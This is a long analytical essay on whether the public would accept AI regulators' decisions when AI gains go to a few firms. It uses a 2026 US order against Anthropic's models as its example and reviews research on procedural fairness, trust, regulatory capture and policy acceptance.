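# Would the public accept AI regulators' decisions if the gains from AI go to a few?

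## What legitimacy, acceptance and capture mean

Public acceptance of AI regulation is ordinary people's willingness to go along with the decisions of AI oversight bodies. An AI oversight body is a public or publicly mandated organisation that tests, licenses, restricts or penalises AI systems or their developers. Such bodies already exist, with very different powers, and some of their decisions inconvenience the public, for example by delaying a model's release for months or requiring passport checks on a website. Many people also expect most of the gains from AI to go to a few firms and their owners. Does that expectation make people less willing to accept safety decisions, and if so, can a well-designed body regain their acceptance? Psychologists, political scientists and historians of regulation have studied closely related questions for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They don't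 all use the same terms in the same way, so this section begins with definitions.

### One blocked model and four kinds of acceptance

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from letting any foreign national use its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after the company promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

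Five months later Anthropic sold shares to the public. Each of its seven co-founders was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to CBS News in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an estimate that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper, and that some 600 early ones passed $100 million. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so the money may not stay with them.

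For two and a half weeks, the Commerce Department did the work of an AI oversight body, although it is not a specialist AI regulator and used export law rather than an AI safety statute. It acted on security grounds against a firm whose owners were about to become very rich.

Suppose a pollster had asked Fable 5's customers that June whether they accepted the order. A "yes" could have meant at least four things. Some customers might have agreed with the order because they thought the model was dangerous and wanted it off. Others might have deferred, thinking the order was a mistake but that the Department had the right to decide. Others might simply have complied, by moving to another model and not looking for a way back in. And many people who were annoyed would have taken no action against the order, such as writing to a representative or changing their vote. This last kind of acceptance,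 not mobilising against a decision, may reflect contentment, but indifference and hopelessness look the same from outside.

These can easily occur separately. Anthropic complied within hours while calling the affair a "misunderstanding". It also partly deferred. In the statement that ABC News carried in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent and fair. In its view, this action did not meet that standard. Anthropic is a company, not the public, but an ordinary user could hold the same mixture of views.

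Compliance also depends on the technology. If a developer turns off a model that runs on its own servers, users can't keep using it, whether or not they accept the decision. But a user can get around an identity check by borrowing a friend's account. So a high rate of compliance is little evidence of acceptance unless users could have broken the rule.

Acceptance is the willingness to go along with a particular decision, and researchers measure it by what people say or what they do. Legitimacy is the belief that the body making the decision has the right to decide, and that people ought to accept its decisions even when they dislike them. Deferring is the only one of the four reactions that depends on legitimacy, because people who agree with a ban or cannot get round it can go along with it without believing that the regulator had the right to impose it.

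### Procedures, outcomes and shares

Procedural fairness is how fair people think a decision-making process is. Researchers usually break it into voice, neutrality, respect and reasons. An oversight body gives people voice when it takes evidence from a model's users before it rules. It is neutral if it runs the same tests on a large company's model as on a start-up's. Respect is how it treats the people affected. For example, someone who fails an automated age check might get a civil explanation and a person to appeal to, or might get a locked account.

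The June order is a good example of a decision issued without detailed reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon with no specific details of the security concern. The company inferred that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and argued publicly that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other available models could also find. This is one party's account, and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment. But without specific reasons from the government, nobody outside could tell whether the company's reply addressed the actual concern.

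Outcome favourability is how far a decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason for wanting it. A programmer who had built a week's work around Fable 5 got an unfavourable outcome on 12 June, and a salesman at a rival AI company got a favourable one. Neither outcome shows whether the decision was fair. Distributive fairness is how fair people think the division of benefits and burdens is. If a regulator charged every developer the same fee for safety testing, an employee of a large developer might be glad of the fee because it hurts small competitors more, but still admit that it is unfair.

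Institutional trust, which is closely related to legitimacy, is the expectation that an institution will act competently, honestly and in the public's interest. A person may trust a university laboratory to test AI models well and still deny that it has any right to ban one. People also often grant that courts and tax offices have the right to decide, while expecting little of their judgment.

### Easton's two kinds of support

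The political scientist David Easton gave the standard account of how people can dislike what an institution does and still support it. He set it out in a 1965 book and defended it against a decade of critics in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what the authorities have recently done. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, a store of goodwill that lets people put up with decisions they oppose. It takes the form of trust or a belief in legitimacy. A customer who was angry about losing Fable 5, but thought that some public body must be able to stop a dangerous model, had low specific support and high diffuse support.

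The two can also decline together. Writing soon after the Watergate scandal, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, which would be a very large change in attitude. Attitudes to an AI regulator could shift in the same way, from "the director got this one wrong" to "that agency always sides with the companies".

Diffuse and specific support are hard to tell apart in survey data. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, who studied opinion about the US Supreme Court, measured diffuse support by asking whether people thought the Court carried out its duties impartially and competently. The answers tracked people's views on policy more closely than expected, and Easton suggested that the questions might have been measuring specific support. A survey that asks whether an AI agency is "competent and impartial" risks doing the same,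 especially in the week after a big ruling.

Compliance can also be a misleading measure of support. A study of the Iowa legislature treated people's readiness to obey its laws as one sign of support. Easton thought this reasonable in a quiet period without coercion. But if the legislature had passed a law that Iowans hated and ignored, their answers would not necessarily have shown low support for the legislature itself.

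*Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* found no support for the idea that people acquire goodwill toward their political system in childhood and keep it through later disappointments. Among West Germans interviewed twice between 1974 and 1976, attitudes to the system moved with satisfaction with its performance, though in a complicated way. The Federal Republic was then only about 25 years old, which may limit how far the finding applies to older democracies. The country's newness arguably makes it a better comparison for AI, because no adult today grew up with an AI oversight body. A new one starts with whatever goodwill carries over from the government around it, and its early decisions will probably matter a lot.

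### Captured gains are not regulatory capture

"Capture" can refer to two different complaints. Gains are captured when the benefits of a technology or resource go mainly to a few firms or an elite, or when people believe they do. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it regulates.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest was in that case, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong. The evidence should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that an industry does well under a regulator is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter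 and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

In the Fable 5 case, the gains seem to have gone to a few people without regulatory capture. The founders became billionaires many times over, even though the government had pulled their newest product from the market over their objections. Capture is defined here as a consistent or repeated pattern, so one decision can't settle whether it occurred, but the owners' wealth isn't evidence of it either.

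A regulator can also be captured without the gains going to a few. The US Civil Aeronautics Board once controlled which airlines could fly which routes. Carpenter and Moss regard its control of entry as probably the nearest American case to a full demonstration of capture, though they find the proof of industry intent incomplete. Yet the airlines' owners did not keep the gains from flying. On the usual economic account, airlines that could not undercut each other on fares competed with extra flights and better meals instead, which used up much of what the protection was worth. A clearer, imaginary example is a licensing board that ten thousand barbers control and use to keep newcomers out. The barbers have captured the board, but each of them earns only slightly more.

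Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulator worse but the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. This matters for acceptance because a citizen can reasonably defer to a weakly captured regulator while wanting it reformed.

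The public may well not draw any of these distinctions. Carpenter and Moss think widespread belief in capture weakens trust in government whether or not the belief is true, and someone who sees AI founders grow rich while a regulator oversees them could easily conclude that the regulator is complicit.

The opposite danger is that the public accepts a regulator that doesn't deserve it. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railroads. Olney wrote that the Commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and does not prove that the railroads captured the Commission.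 But it does illustrate how a toothless regulator might be popular because it looks like a real one.

### Three things that studies call "the outcome"

Researchers often report that a fair procedure makes people accept a bad outcome. "Outcome" in that sentence could refer to any of the following:

1. Whether the decision suits me. This is outcome favourability. I wanted Fable 5 and I lost it.
2. Whether the decision spreads its costs fairly. Perhaps large corporate customers keep a private version of the model while everyone else waits.
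3. Whether the surrounding economy is fair. The model comes back, the waiting was equal for all, and seven people still end up with about $20 billion each.

The second and third both concern distributive fairness, but on different scales. An oversight body controls the second at least in part, and has almost no control over the third, which depends on taxes, share ownership, wages and competition law.

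In most studies of procedural fairness, participants win or lose something, with or without a chance to speak, and then rate the decision. These studies don't vary how gains are shared across the economy, so their results may not carry over to AI regulators when the gains from AI go to a few. A hearing can reassure a person who lost that the officials took their case seriously, but it is much less clear what it does for a person whose complaint is that other people own the industry. On the other hand, people may judge a safety decision without thinking about the economy at all, since it is remote from any single ruling. Either guess is defensible before looking at the evidence.

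### Restrictions on firms and restrictions on users

Safety rules also differ in whom they directly affect. A restriction on firms directly burdens AI developers, for example by requiring testing or blocking a release. A restriction on users directly affects ordinary people, for example through withheld features, identity checks or delayed access. Some rules are both, such as the Commerce Department's June order, which was addressed to one company but also took the two models away from all their customers. Users can also lose access without a regulator's involvement. In September 2026, Google chose to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

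If people think AI developers have captured more than their share of the gains, they might be more willing to accept rules that cost developers money and less willing to accept rules that restrict users. A rule that costs developers money puts the burden on those best able to carry it, and may feel like a small correction. But when users have to give up a feature or hand over an identity document while the firm keeps its profits, "we all have to make sacrifices for safety" sounds hollow.

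Two polls weakly support the first half. A vast majority of Americans favour making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a Harris poll that Carpenter and Moss cite found that 69% of Americans favoured stricter regulation of banks and 70% favoured stricter regulation of executive pay, at a time when trust in the federal government was below 20%. But neither poll shows that unequal gains caused the support, which may just have come from fear of AI or anger about the crash.

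The first half could also be wrong. Large firms sometimes benefit from costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that this happened with US limits on cotton dust in factories, where the big firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply. Carpenter and Moss think Viscusi was too quick to see capture there, but voters may be just as quick to see it in AI rules. If they think mandatory testing protects the biggest AI companies from competition, captured gains would lower acceptance of both kinds of rule.

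This is a hypothesis, but it is fairly easy to test in principle. Researchers could tell one random group of people that a few firms will take most of the gains from AI, tell another that the gains will spread widely, and ask both about a blocked release and an identity check. If the hypothesis is right, the first group will be more supportive of the block and more opposed to the check. If that group is more opposed to both, distrust of the industry has spread to its regulator. If the groups don't differ, the distribution of gains matters less than argued here.

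Even a positive result on the blocked release would need careful interpretation, since people might approve of the decision because it hurts the rich. Easton calls this specific support, meaning support that depends on liking the outcome. It could disappear the first time the same body finds a model safe and lets the company sell it.

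## Experiments on fair procedures and unfair outcomes

A safety regulator will often have to make decisions people dislike, so people need some other reason to accept them. Psychologists have studied one possible reason, a fair procedure, since the 1970s. In many experiments, people accepted a bad result more readily when they thought the procedure behind it was fair, a finding known as the fair process effect. Most of the participants were students or employees, and none of the researchers were studying AI regulation. The effect also seems to be much weaker when people distrust whoever is deciding, which matters a lot for AI regulators.

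### How psychologists found the effect

For their 1975 book, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments in which students took part in simulated legal disputes under different rules. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, explain the book's main distinction between process control, which is how far people can present evidence before a decision, and decision control, which is a say in the decision itself. Thibaut and Walker found that the fairness of the procedure affected how disputants reacted to the verdict and what they thought of the people responsible for it. Robert Folger took up the idea in a 1977 experiment on pay, which Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, cite as an example of the fair process effect.

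These experiments left open whether people like having a say only because they expect it to get them a better result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment in which an experimenter set undergraduates a target for how much of a clerical task they had to finish. One group gave their views before the experimenter chose the target. Another group could comment only after hearing that the target was settled. The rest could not comment. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their opinions could no longer change the target, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

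The students who spoke late knew that the target was already set, so this result doesn't show that sham consultations work. If an AI agency privately settled a matter and then invited the public to "shape" it, people would probably react worse once they found out.

### Why speaking might help when nothing can change

Thibaut and Walker's own explanation was self-interest. People want good results, and a procedure that lets them argue their case should produce better ones over time. Brockner and Wiesenfeld explain how this could make a single loss easier to accept. Procedures tend to last, so people use them to predict later decisions. Someone who loses but expects the same rules at the next hearing, and thinks they could win it, has less reason to turn against the system.

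Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988. They suggested that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and take officials' treatment of them as a sign of that standing. This would explain why being able to comment helps even when the comment changes nothing. It also fits a finding, reported by Skitka and colleagues, that people give more weight to procedure and treatment, relative to material results, when they have low status or when something has made them worry about their status.

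The 1990 experiment supports both explanations, since speaking early worked better than speaking late, and speaking late worked better than not speaking at all. But the explanations have different implications for an AI oversight body. If control matters, hearings help only when users think they could change some ruling, now or later, and people who believe the industry always wins won't think so. If standing matters, respectful treatment could help even people with no hope of winning, but only if they see the body as acting for a group they belong to. Someone who thinks the agency serves a wealthy elite may not care what it thinks of them.

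Folger's own theory, referent cognitions theory, bears more directly on AI gains that go to a few. It holds that people resent a result only when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure fails to justify the one they got. Folger and two colleagues tested this in 1983 on 60 female undergraduates, all of whom did badly after a change of rules. Half believed that they would have done better under the old rules, and half that they would have done just as badly. Some got a good explanation for the change and others didn't. The women who believed the change had hurt them and got no good explanation were especially angry and resentful. When AI founders are visibly growing rich, people can easily imagine a better result, so on this theory a poor explanation should cause more resentment than usual.

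Explanations are also among the better-supported parts of procedural fairness. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier results from 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected both judgments of fairness and how people responded. If Anthropic's account of the June 2026 order is right, and the letter gave no specifics, the Commerce Department passed up a fairly easy way to win acceptance, though it may have had security reasons for doing so.

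### Procedure matters most when the outcome is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and repeatedly found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions much more when they got a bad outcome than when they got a good one. People reacted especially negatively when the outcome was bad and the procedure was unfair. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

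In a 1993 experiment, Jerald Greenberg had 102 undergraduates do clerical work and paid some of them fairly and others too little. He also varied whether the amount had a sound basis and how considerately the experimenter told them about it. He then measured how much money the students took that wasn't theirs, whereas many of the other studies rely on questionnaires. Students who received both unfair pay and an unfair procedure stole the most.

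Greenberg's other study is the review's closest parallel to a safety restriction on users. It covered 732 clerical employees of a financial company that had introduced a smoking ban. The more a person smoked, the worse the ban was for them. Thorough information and a considerate manner affected heavy smokers' acceptance of the ban more than that of people who smoked little. Employees' attitudes to workplace smoking bans in general did not show this pattern.

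Brockner and colleagues asked 218 laid-off workers queuing for unemployment benefits whether they wanted the government to regulate layoffs. Severance pay and advance notice interacted in the usual way, so workers who had received little severance pay and no warning stood out in their demand for regulation. People who think AI companies have treated them badly might similarly want tighter rules for those companies, but they might not trust the agency that writes the rules.

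Not every study found this pattern. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table lists studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and some barely meet that standard. In a study of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, five of 18 possible interactions were significant (chance alone would produce about one). Other studies found no interaction, and a few found the reverse. One of these reversals came from a study of self-esteem among students who had just received exam results, perhaps because students with bad marks can't blame anyone else if the exam was fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things, so their review shows a recurring direction but gives no average effect size to apply to AI.

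### Distrust can reverse the pattern

*Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, a later working paper by Brockner, Bianchi and colleagues (2011), complicated this picture by arguing that people judge a decision against what they expected. People who trust an authority react well unless the outcome and the procedure are both bad, while people who distrust it react badly unless both are good. The trusting reaction can be called the cushioning pattern, because a fair procedure cushions a bad outcome and a good outcome cushions an unfair procedure.

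Four of the paper's five studies were surveys of working people, two in the United States, one in the Netherlands and one in Britain. In all four, the combined effect of procedure and outcome depended on trust, as the researchers had predicted. The cushioning pattern was not statistically significant in any of the full samples. The researchers suggest that people may have become less trusting of authorities since the earlier studies. If so, the 1996 review describes a more trusting public than AI regulators will face.

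The remaining study was an online experiment with 247 adults. Each imagined applying for a desirable job through a selection process with nine parts, such as intelligence tests and interviews. They read that the manager in charge was known to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, then whether they had got the job, and finally whether the decision had taken account of all nine parts or only one. They rated how attractive they found the organisation from 1 to 7.

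Among applicants who didn't get the job, a fair procedure raised the average rating from 2.90 to 4.94 when the manager was trustworthy, but only from 2.97 to 3.15 when the manager was untrustworthy.

Participants also rated how trustworthy the manager seemed after the decision. When the manager had a bad reputation, rejected applicants gave an average rating of 2.43 after an unfair procedure and 2.75 after a fair one. The average was 4.11 among applicants who got both a fair procedure and a job offer. A fair procedure alone did little to repair a bad reputation, but participants saw only one decision, and real regulators make many.

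Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015) published a three-study version under almost the same title and reported the same two patterns. Brockner and Bianchi conclude in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities* that an untrusted authority needs both a favourable outcome and a fair process to get a relatively positive reaction. The job experiment doesn't quite support that. Applicants who got the job from the untrustworthy manager by an unfair procedure still rated the organisation at 4.02, about a point higher than rejected applicants did. Among participants with an untrustworthy manager, the interaction was not statistically significant. The experiment is stronger evidence that distrust removes the benefit of a fair procedure for people who lose than that distrust makes a good outcome worthless.

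### The two patterns in numbers

A short formula makes the difference easier to see. Let A be acceptance. Let P be 1 if the procedure is fair and 0 if it is not, and let O be 1 if the outcome is fair and 0 if it is not. Then:

A = b₀ + b₁P + b₂O + b₃PO

Here b₀ is acceptance when both the procedure and the outcome are unfair, b₁ is what a fair procedure adds when the outcome is unfair, and b₂ is what a fair outcome adds when the procedure is unfair. The coefficient b₃ is the extra gain or loss in acceptance when both are fair, so a fair procedure adds b₁ + b₃ when the outcome is fair.

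The table compares results calculated from invented coefficients with the real averages from the job experiment, where getting the job stands in for a fair outcome. The coefficients b₀ to b₃ are (3, 3, 3.5, −2.5) for the cushioning pattern and (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5) for the double test.

| Procedure | Outcome | Cushioning (invented) | Double test (invented) | Trustworthy manager (real) | Untrustworthy manager (real) |
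|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Bad | 3 | 3.5 | 2.90 | 2.97 |
| Fair | Bad | 6 | 4 | 4.94 | 3.15 |
| Unfair | Good | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 | 4.02 |
| Fair | Good | 7 | 7 | 6.00 | 5.03 |

In the invented numbers, when the outcome is unfair, a fair procedure adds 3 points under cushioning and 0.5 under the double test. When the outcome is fair, it adds 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points under cushioning and 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 under the double test. The real averages show the same pattern, but less strongly. They imply coefficients of (2.90, 2.04, 2.35, −1.29) for the trustworthy manager and (2.97, 0.18, 1.05, 0.83) for the untrustworthy one.

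Suppose people see the economy as unfair and carry this judgment over to an AI regulator's decisions, so that O = 0. If they trust the regulator, a good procedure makes up for most of the unfairness, raising acceptance to 6 out of a maximum of 7. If they distrust it, even the best hearings and clearest reasons raise acceptance only from 3.5 to 4. A distrusted regulator would still have reason to keep its procedure fair, because if the outcome later became fair, acceptance would rise to 7 with a fair procedure and only to 4 without one.

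A lot depends on the assumption that O = 0. In these experiments, the outcome was something that happened to the participants themselves, such as a verdict, their pay or a job offer. If people judge a regulator by how its own rulings spread the costs, rather than by the fortunes of AI founders, then the regulator partly controls O and could pass the double test even if people distrust it.

Trust can also change. In earlier research by Brockner and others, employees seemed to use the fairness of a procedure to decide whether to trust management. Some of those studies took place during layoffs and relocations, and Brockner, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that upheaval makes people reconsider whom they trust. A new AI agency might benefit from that at a time of rapid change, and its early procedures would then matter more than the table implies. However, in the two surveys that allowed a check,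 the dependence on existing trust was strongest among employees who were new to their jobs, and everyone would be new to dealing with a new agency.

### Tests on public policy in China

The trust studies so far are about employers. The nearest tests on public policy come from China, where *Procedural justice and trust in authority* (Wu, 2016) set out a research programme on why people accept or reject policies. Wu started from the frequent mass protests there, which suggested that many people did not accept the policies.

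*Do the compensatory effects of outcome and procedure on policy acceptance depend ...* reports two studies on different policies, one in which university students read a scenario and one that surveyed the residents of a city. In both, a fair procedure softened the effect of an unfavourable outcome on acceptance of the policy, but only among people who trusted the authorities.

That is a different result from the double test. In the formula, no interaction means b₃ is about zero, so a fair procedure adds about the same amount whether the outcome is good or bad. That amount could be large, small or zero.

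*How do cognitive and affective trust impact process–outcome interaction?*, a scenario study of 373 Chinese undergraduates, did find the double test. It separated cognitive trust, roughly a belief that an authority is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond. Only cognitive trust determined which pattern appeared. If the same is true elsewhere, an AI agency would gain more from a record of competent testing than from being liked.

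In the Chinese studies, fair procedures soften people's reactions to bad policy outcomes when trust is high. The results conflict when trust is low, which is the case that matters more for a distrusted AI regulator. People may also answer questions about trust in the authorities more cautiously in China than in a democracy, which would make it harder to tell who belongs in the low-trust group.

### Unfavourable, unfair or morally wrong

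Brockner and Wiesenfeld treated unfavourable and unfair outcomes as nearly the same, because both interacted with procedural fairness in the same way. In several laboratory studies, people also judged a result less fair simply because it was worse. Linda Skitka, Jennifer Winquist and Susan Hutchinson concluded in a 2003 meta-analysis that people do distinguish unfair outcomes from unfavourable ones. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt cites their work to support the view that perceived fairness is distinct from satisfaction with the result.

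People who benefit from AI can still object to the gains going to a few. Experiments on people who lost a hearing or a job are fairly weak evidence about how those who benefit would react.

Procedure may matter even less to people who object to a decision because they think it is morally wrong. According to Skitka and colleagues, people with a moral conviction about an outcome don't need to rely on an authority's reputation, because they can check whether it got the answer right. If it didn't, they conclude that the system is broken. Skitka (2002) studied convictions about abortion, civil rights and immigration. When political institutions didn't threaten those convictions, holding them was unrelated to how fair people thought the institutions were. When there was a threat, the strength of the conviction predicted acceptance, but earlier views of procedural fairness did not. Mullen and Nadler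 (2008) also found effects on behaviour. Participants who read about a trial verdict that offended their moral convictions were more likely to leave with a borrowed pen.

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed Skitka's conclusion in 2008, arguing that procedural fairness still influences people who hold strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied the same year in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that what people thought of the procedure beforehand had little or no effect on whether they accepted the decision.

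People asked about a procedure after a ruling they hate may rate it lower because of the ruling. Low ratings would then go with low acceptance even if the procedure had no effect on acceptance. Asking before the ruling avoids this problem, which favours Skitka and Mullen. But it also misses what people learn from how officials handle the case, so it could understate the procedure's effect. Skitka and Mullen concede that people's earlier views of the procedure sometimes predict their later views of it, even among the morally committed. A regulator could therefore get credit for being fair and still not have its decision accepted.

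It is uncertain how many people see AI decisions as moral questions, and the number probably varies with the decision. A three-month delay to a coding model seems like a matter of convenience. People might well see a moral question in whether a company may replace nurses with AI, or in whether a few people should own the technology at all. The law professors Bowers and Robinson describe a similar division in research on criminal justice. Some scholars think the system gets people to comply by enforcing the law fairly, and others think it does so by punishing in line with the public's sense of justice. If AI rulings resemble punishments in this respect, careful hearings won't make up for decisions that most people think are wrong.

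### What students and employees can show about citizens

Experiments on students are good for establishing cause. The researcher decides who gets a fair procedure, so differences in temperament between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. But the stakes are usually small or imaginary, and the students may deal with the authority for only an hour.

Employees have more at stake, and like citizens they remain under the authority afterward. But most of the workplace evidence comes from surveys, and a contented employee may rate the pay, the procedures and the boss all highly. The working paper on trust is more convincing than most because its surveys and its experiment support the same conclusion.

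The public would learn about an AI regulator's procedure differently from both groups. Greenberg's smokers heard the reasons for the ban from their own employer. Most citizens will never attend a hearing about an AI model and will hear about the ruling from the news, a politician or the company that lost. An agency could therefore run an exemplary process and get no credit because hardly anyone noticed. Litigants in court-annexed arbitration are more like citizens because they face a public institution, and the two such samples in the 1996 review showed the cushioning pattern. But each of those litigants had their own case, whereas a policy decision affects many people at once. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues re-examined the link between procedure and acceptance for such decisions.

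## Experiments on how governments and regulators decide

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) warned against assuming that findings about individual cases also hold for policies. They also thought researchers had not clearly distinguished how officials make a decision from how fair people believe the process was. In 2009 they reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure itself, and only three of those examined whether people accepted the decision.

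So they ran 27 experiments of their own in Sweden, plus one more as a check. They concluded that people's acceptance of a policy depends far more on whether they like it than on how the government made the decision. Eighteen of the 27 used imagined scenarios and nine used real decisions. The experiments aren't fully independent, because they came from twelve rounds of data collection and some share participants. Most participants were high school students, but the researchers also recruited teachers, political science undergraduates and travellers at Gothenburg's central station.

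### Four paths to acceptance

A typical scenario concerned a ban on religious symbols in local schools. Participants first said whether they supported a ban. They then read who had made the decision (expert administrators, the local council or citizens in a referendum) and whether the ban had been adopted. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

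Esaiasson and colleagues traced four causal paths through the answers:

- Path A runs from the actual procedure to how fair people think it was.
- Path B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- Path C runs from outcome favourability to perceived fairness, since people who lose tend to think worse of the procedure.
- Path D runs from outcome favourability directly to acceptance.

In procedural fairness theory, a better procedure raises acceptance only by raising perceived fairness, so its effect on acceptance is its effect on perceived fairness multiplied by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. In the first experiment, 312 travellers read that either a referendum or expert administrators had settled the question. With everything rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the procedure's effect on perceived fairness was 0.285 and the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance was 0.378,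 which gives 0.108. The procedure also had a direct effect of −0.011, which brings its total effect to 0.097. The outcome's effect through perceived fairness was 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074, and its direct effect was 0.323, for a total of 0.397.

Multiplying both totals by six converts them to the original scale, which runs from 1 to 7. On that scale, holding a referendum instead of leaving the matter to experts raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4. Someone who lost a referendum was therefore about 1.8 points less accepting than someone who got their way from the experts.

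The four paths also help explain why earlier researchers thought procedure mattered so much. In all 27 experiments, people who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But in 25 of them, getting the preferred outcome also made people rate the process as fairer, which accounts for part of that link. Even path B may overstate the effect of procedure, because the experiments did not randomly assign how fair participants felt the process was. The researchers admit that they probably oversimplified by assuming that fairness affects acceptance but not the reverse.

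The article describes the outcome's effect on acceptance as about twice as strong as the procedure's, but its detailed results suggest a much wider gap. The preferred outcome significantly raised acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure did so in only seven. The simple average effects are 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, or about 2 points and 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The ratio is close to two only in the few experiments where the procedure had its largest effects.

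A referendum is probably the strongest procedural tool a government has for winning acceptance, but no regulator could hold one for every new AI model. Esaiasson and colleagues compared decisions by experts with decisions by elected representatives and found that who decided rarely affected acceptance. This suggests that moving AI decisions from an agency to a legislature, or the reverse, would not by itself increase acceptance much.

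### School classes with real money

In the field experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, which a class could donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The students discussed the choice for about twenty minutes and stated their preferences. Each class then decided by a procedure the researchers had randomly assigned to it. The experiments included 698 students in 33 classes.

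Getting the preferred outcome had an average effect of 0.21 in the experiments with real money, compared with 0.39 in the scenario experiments. Two of the scenario experiments posed the same choice between charity and a party as a hypothetical, and the effect there was above 0.5, so a difference in topic doesn't seem to explain the gap. Those two were small, with 57 and 65 participants, but they suggest that people who only imagine losing overestimate how badly they would take it. Polls about hypothetical AI restrictions could exaggerate resistance for the same reason. The average effect of procedure was also about half as large with real money as in the scenarios.

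The table converts four of the experiments to points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Procedure's effect on perceived fairness | Procedure's effect on acceptance | Preferred outcome's effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, religious symbols (scenario) | 312 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Discussion before experts decide (real money) | 118 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
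| Neutral instead of biased organiser of a vote (real money) | 210 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Referendum instead of council, begging ban (scenario) | 1,001 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The second row is the closest to a public hearing at an expert agency. Students who could discuss the proposal before the experts decided rated the process a full point fairer, but were hardly more willing to accept the result.

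In the third row, the experimenters made some classes vote again to help the side that had just lost. Acceptance was 0.8 points higher in classes where they stayed neutral, the largest effect of procedure in any of the real decisions. This experiment compared a fair vote with blatant meddling, whereas most of the others compared arrangements that are all fairly normal in a democracy, such as secret and open ballots. A regulator with a decent procedure may therefore gain little acceptance by improving it but lose quite a lot if it is obviously biased.

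The last row shows the robustness test, which used a sample of Swedish adults from a randomly recruited panel and an ongoing national controversy over whether towns could ban begging. The referendum's effect on acceptance was not statistically significant, and it was even smaller when the researchers used different questions about fairness and acceptance.

### The missing interaction

The laboratory experiments had suggested that a fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, but Esaiasson and colleagues did not find this pattern. They report this in a footnote without explaining it, though a few explanations are plausible.

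Small samples are probably part of the reason no interaction appeared. The standard error of an interaction in this kind of experiment is about twice that of a main effect. The first experiment could easily have missed an interaction smaller than about 0.11, which is more than the whole effect of the procedure. But it should have detected one as large as in the job-application experiment, where the interaction for a trustworthy manager was −1.29 points, or about −0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. Small samples also don't easily explain why no interaction appeared across 27 experiments.

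Trust could explain more. In the job experiment, the interaction ran in opposite directions for trusted and distrusted managers. The Swedish analysis did not separate trusting people from distrusting people, so opposite interactions in the two groups could have cancelled out on average.

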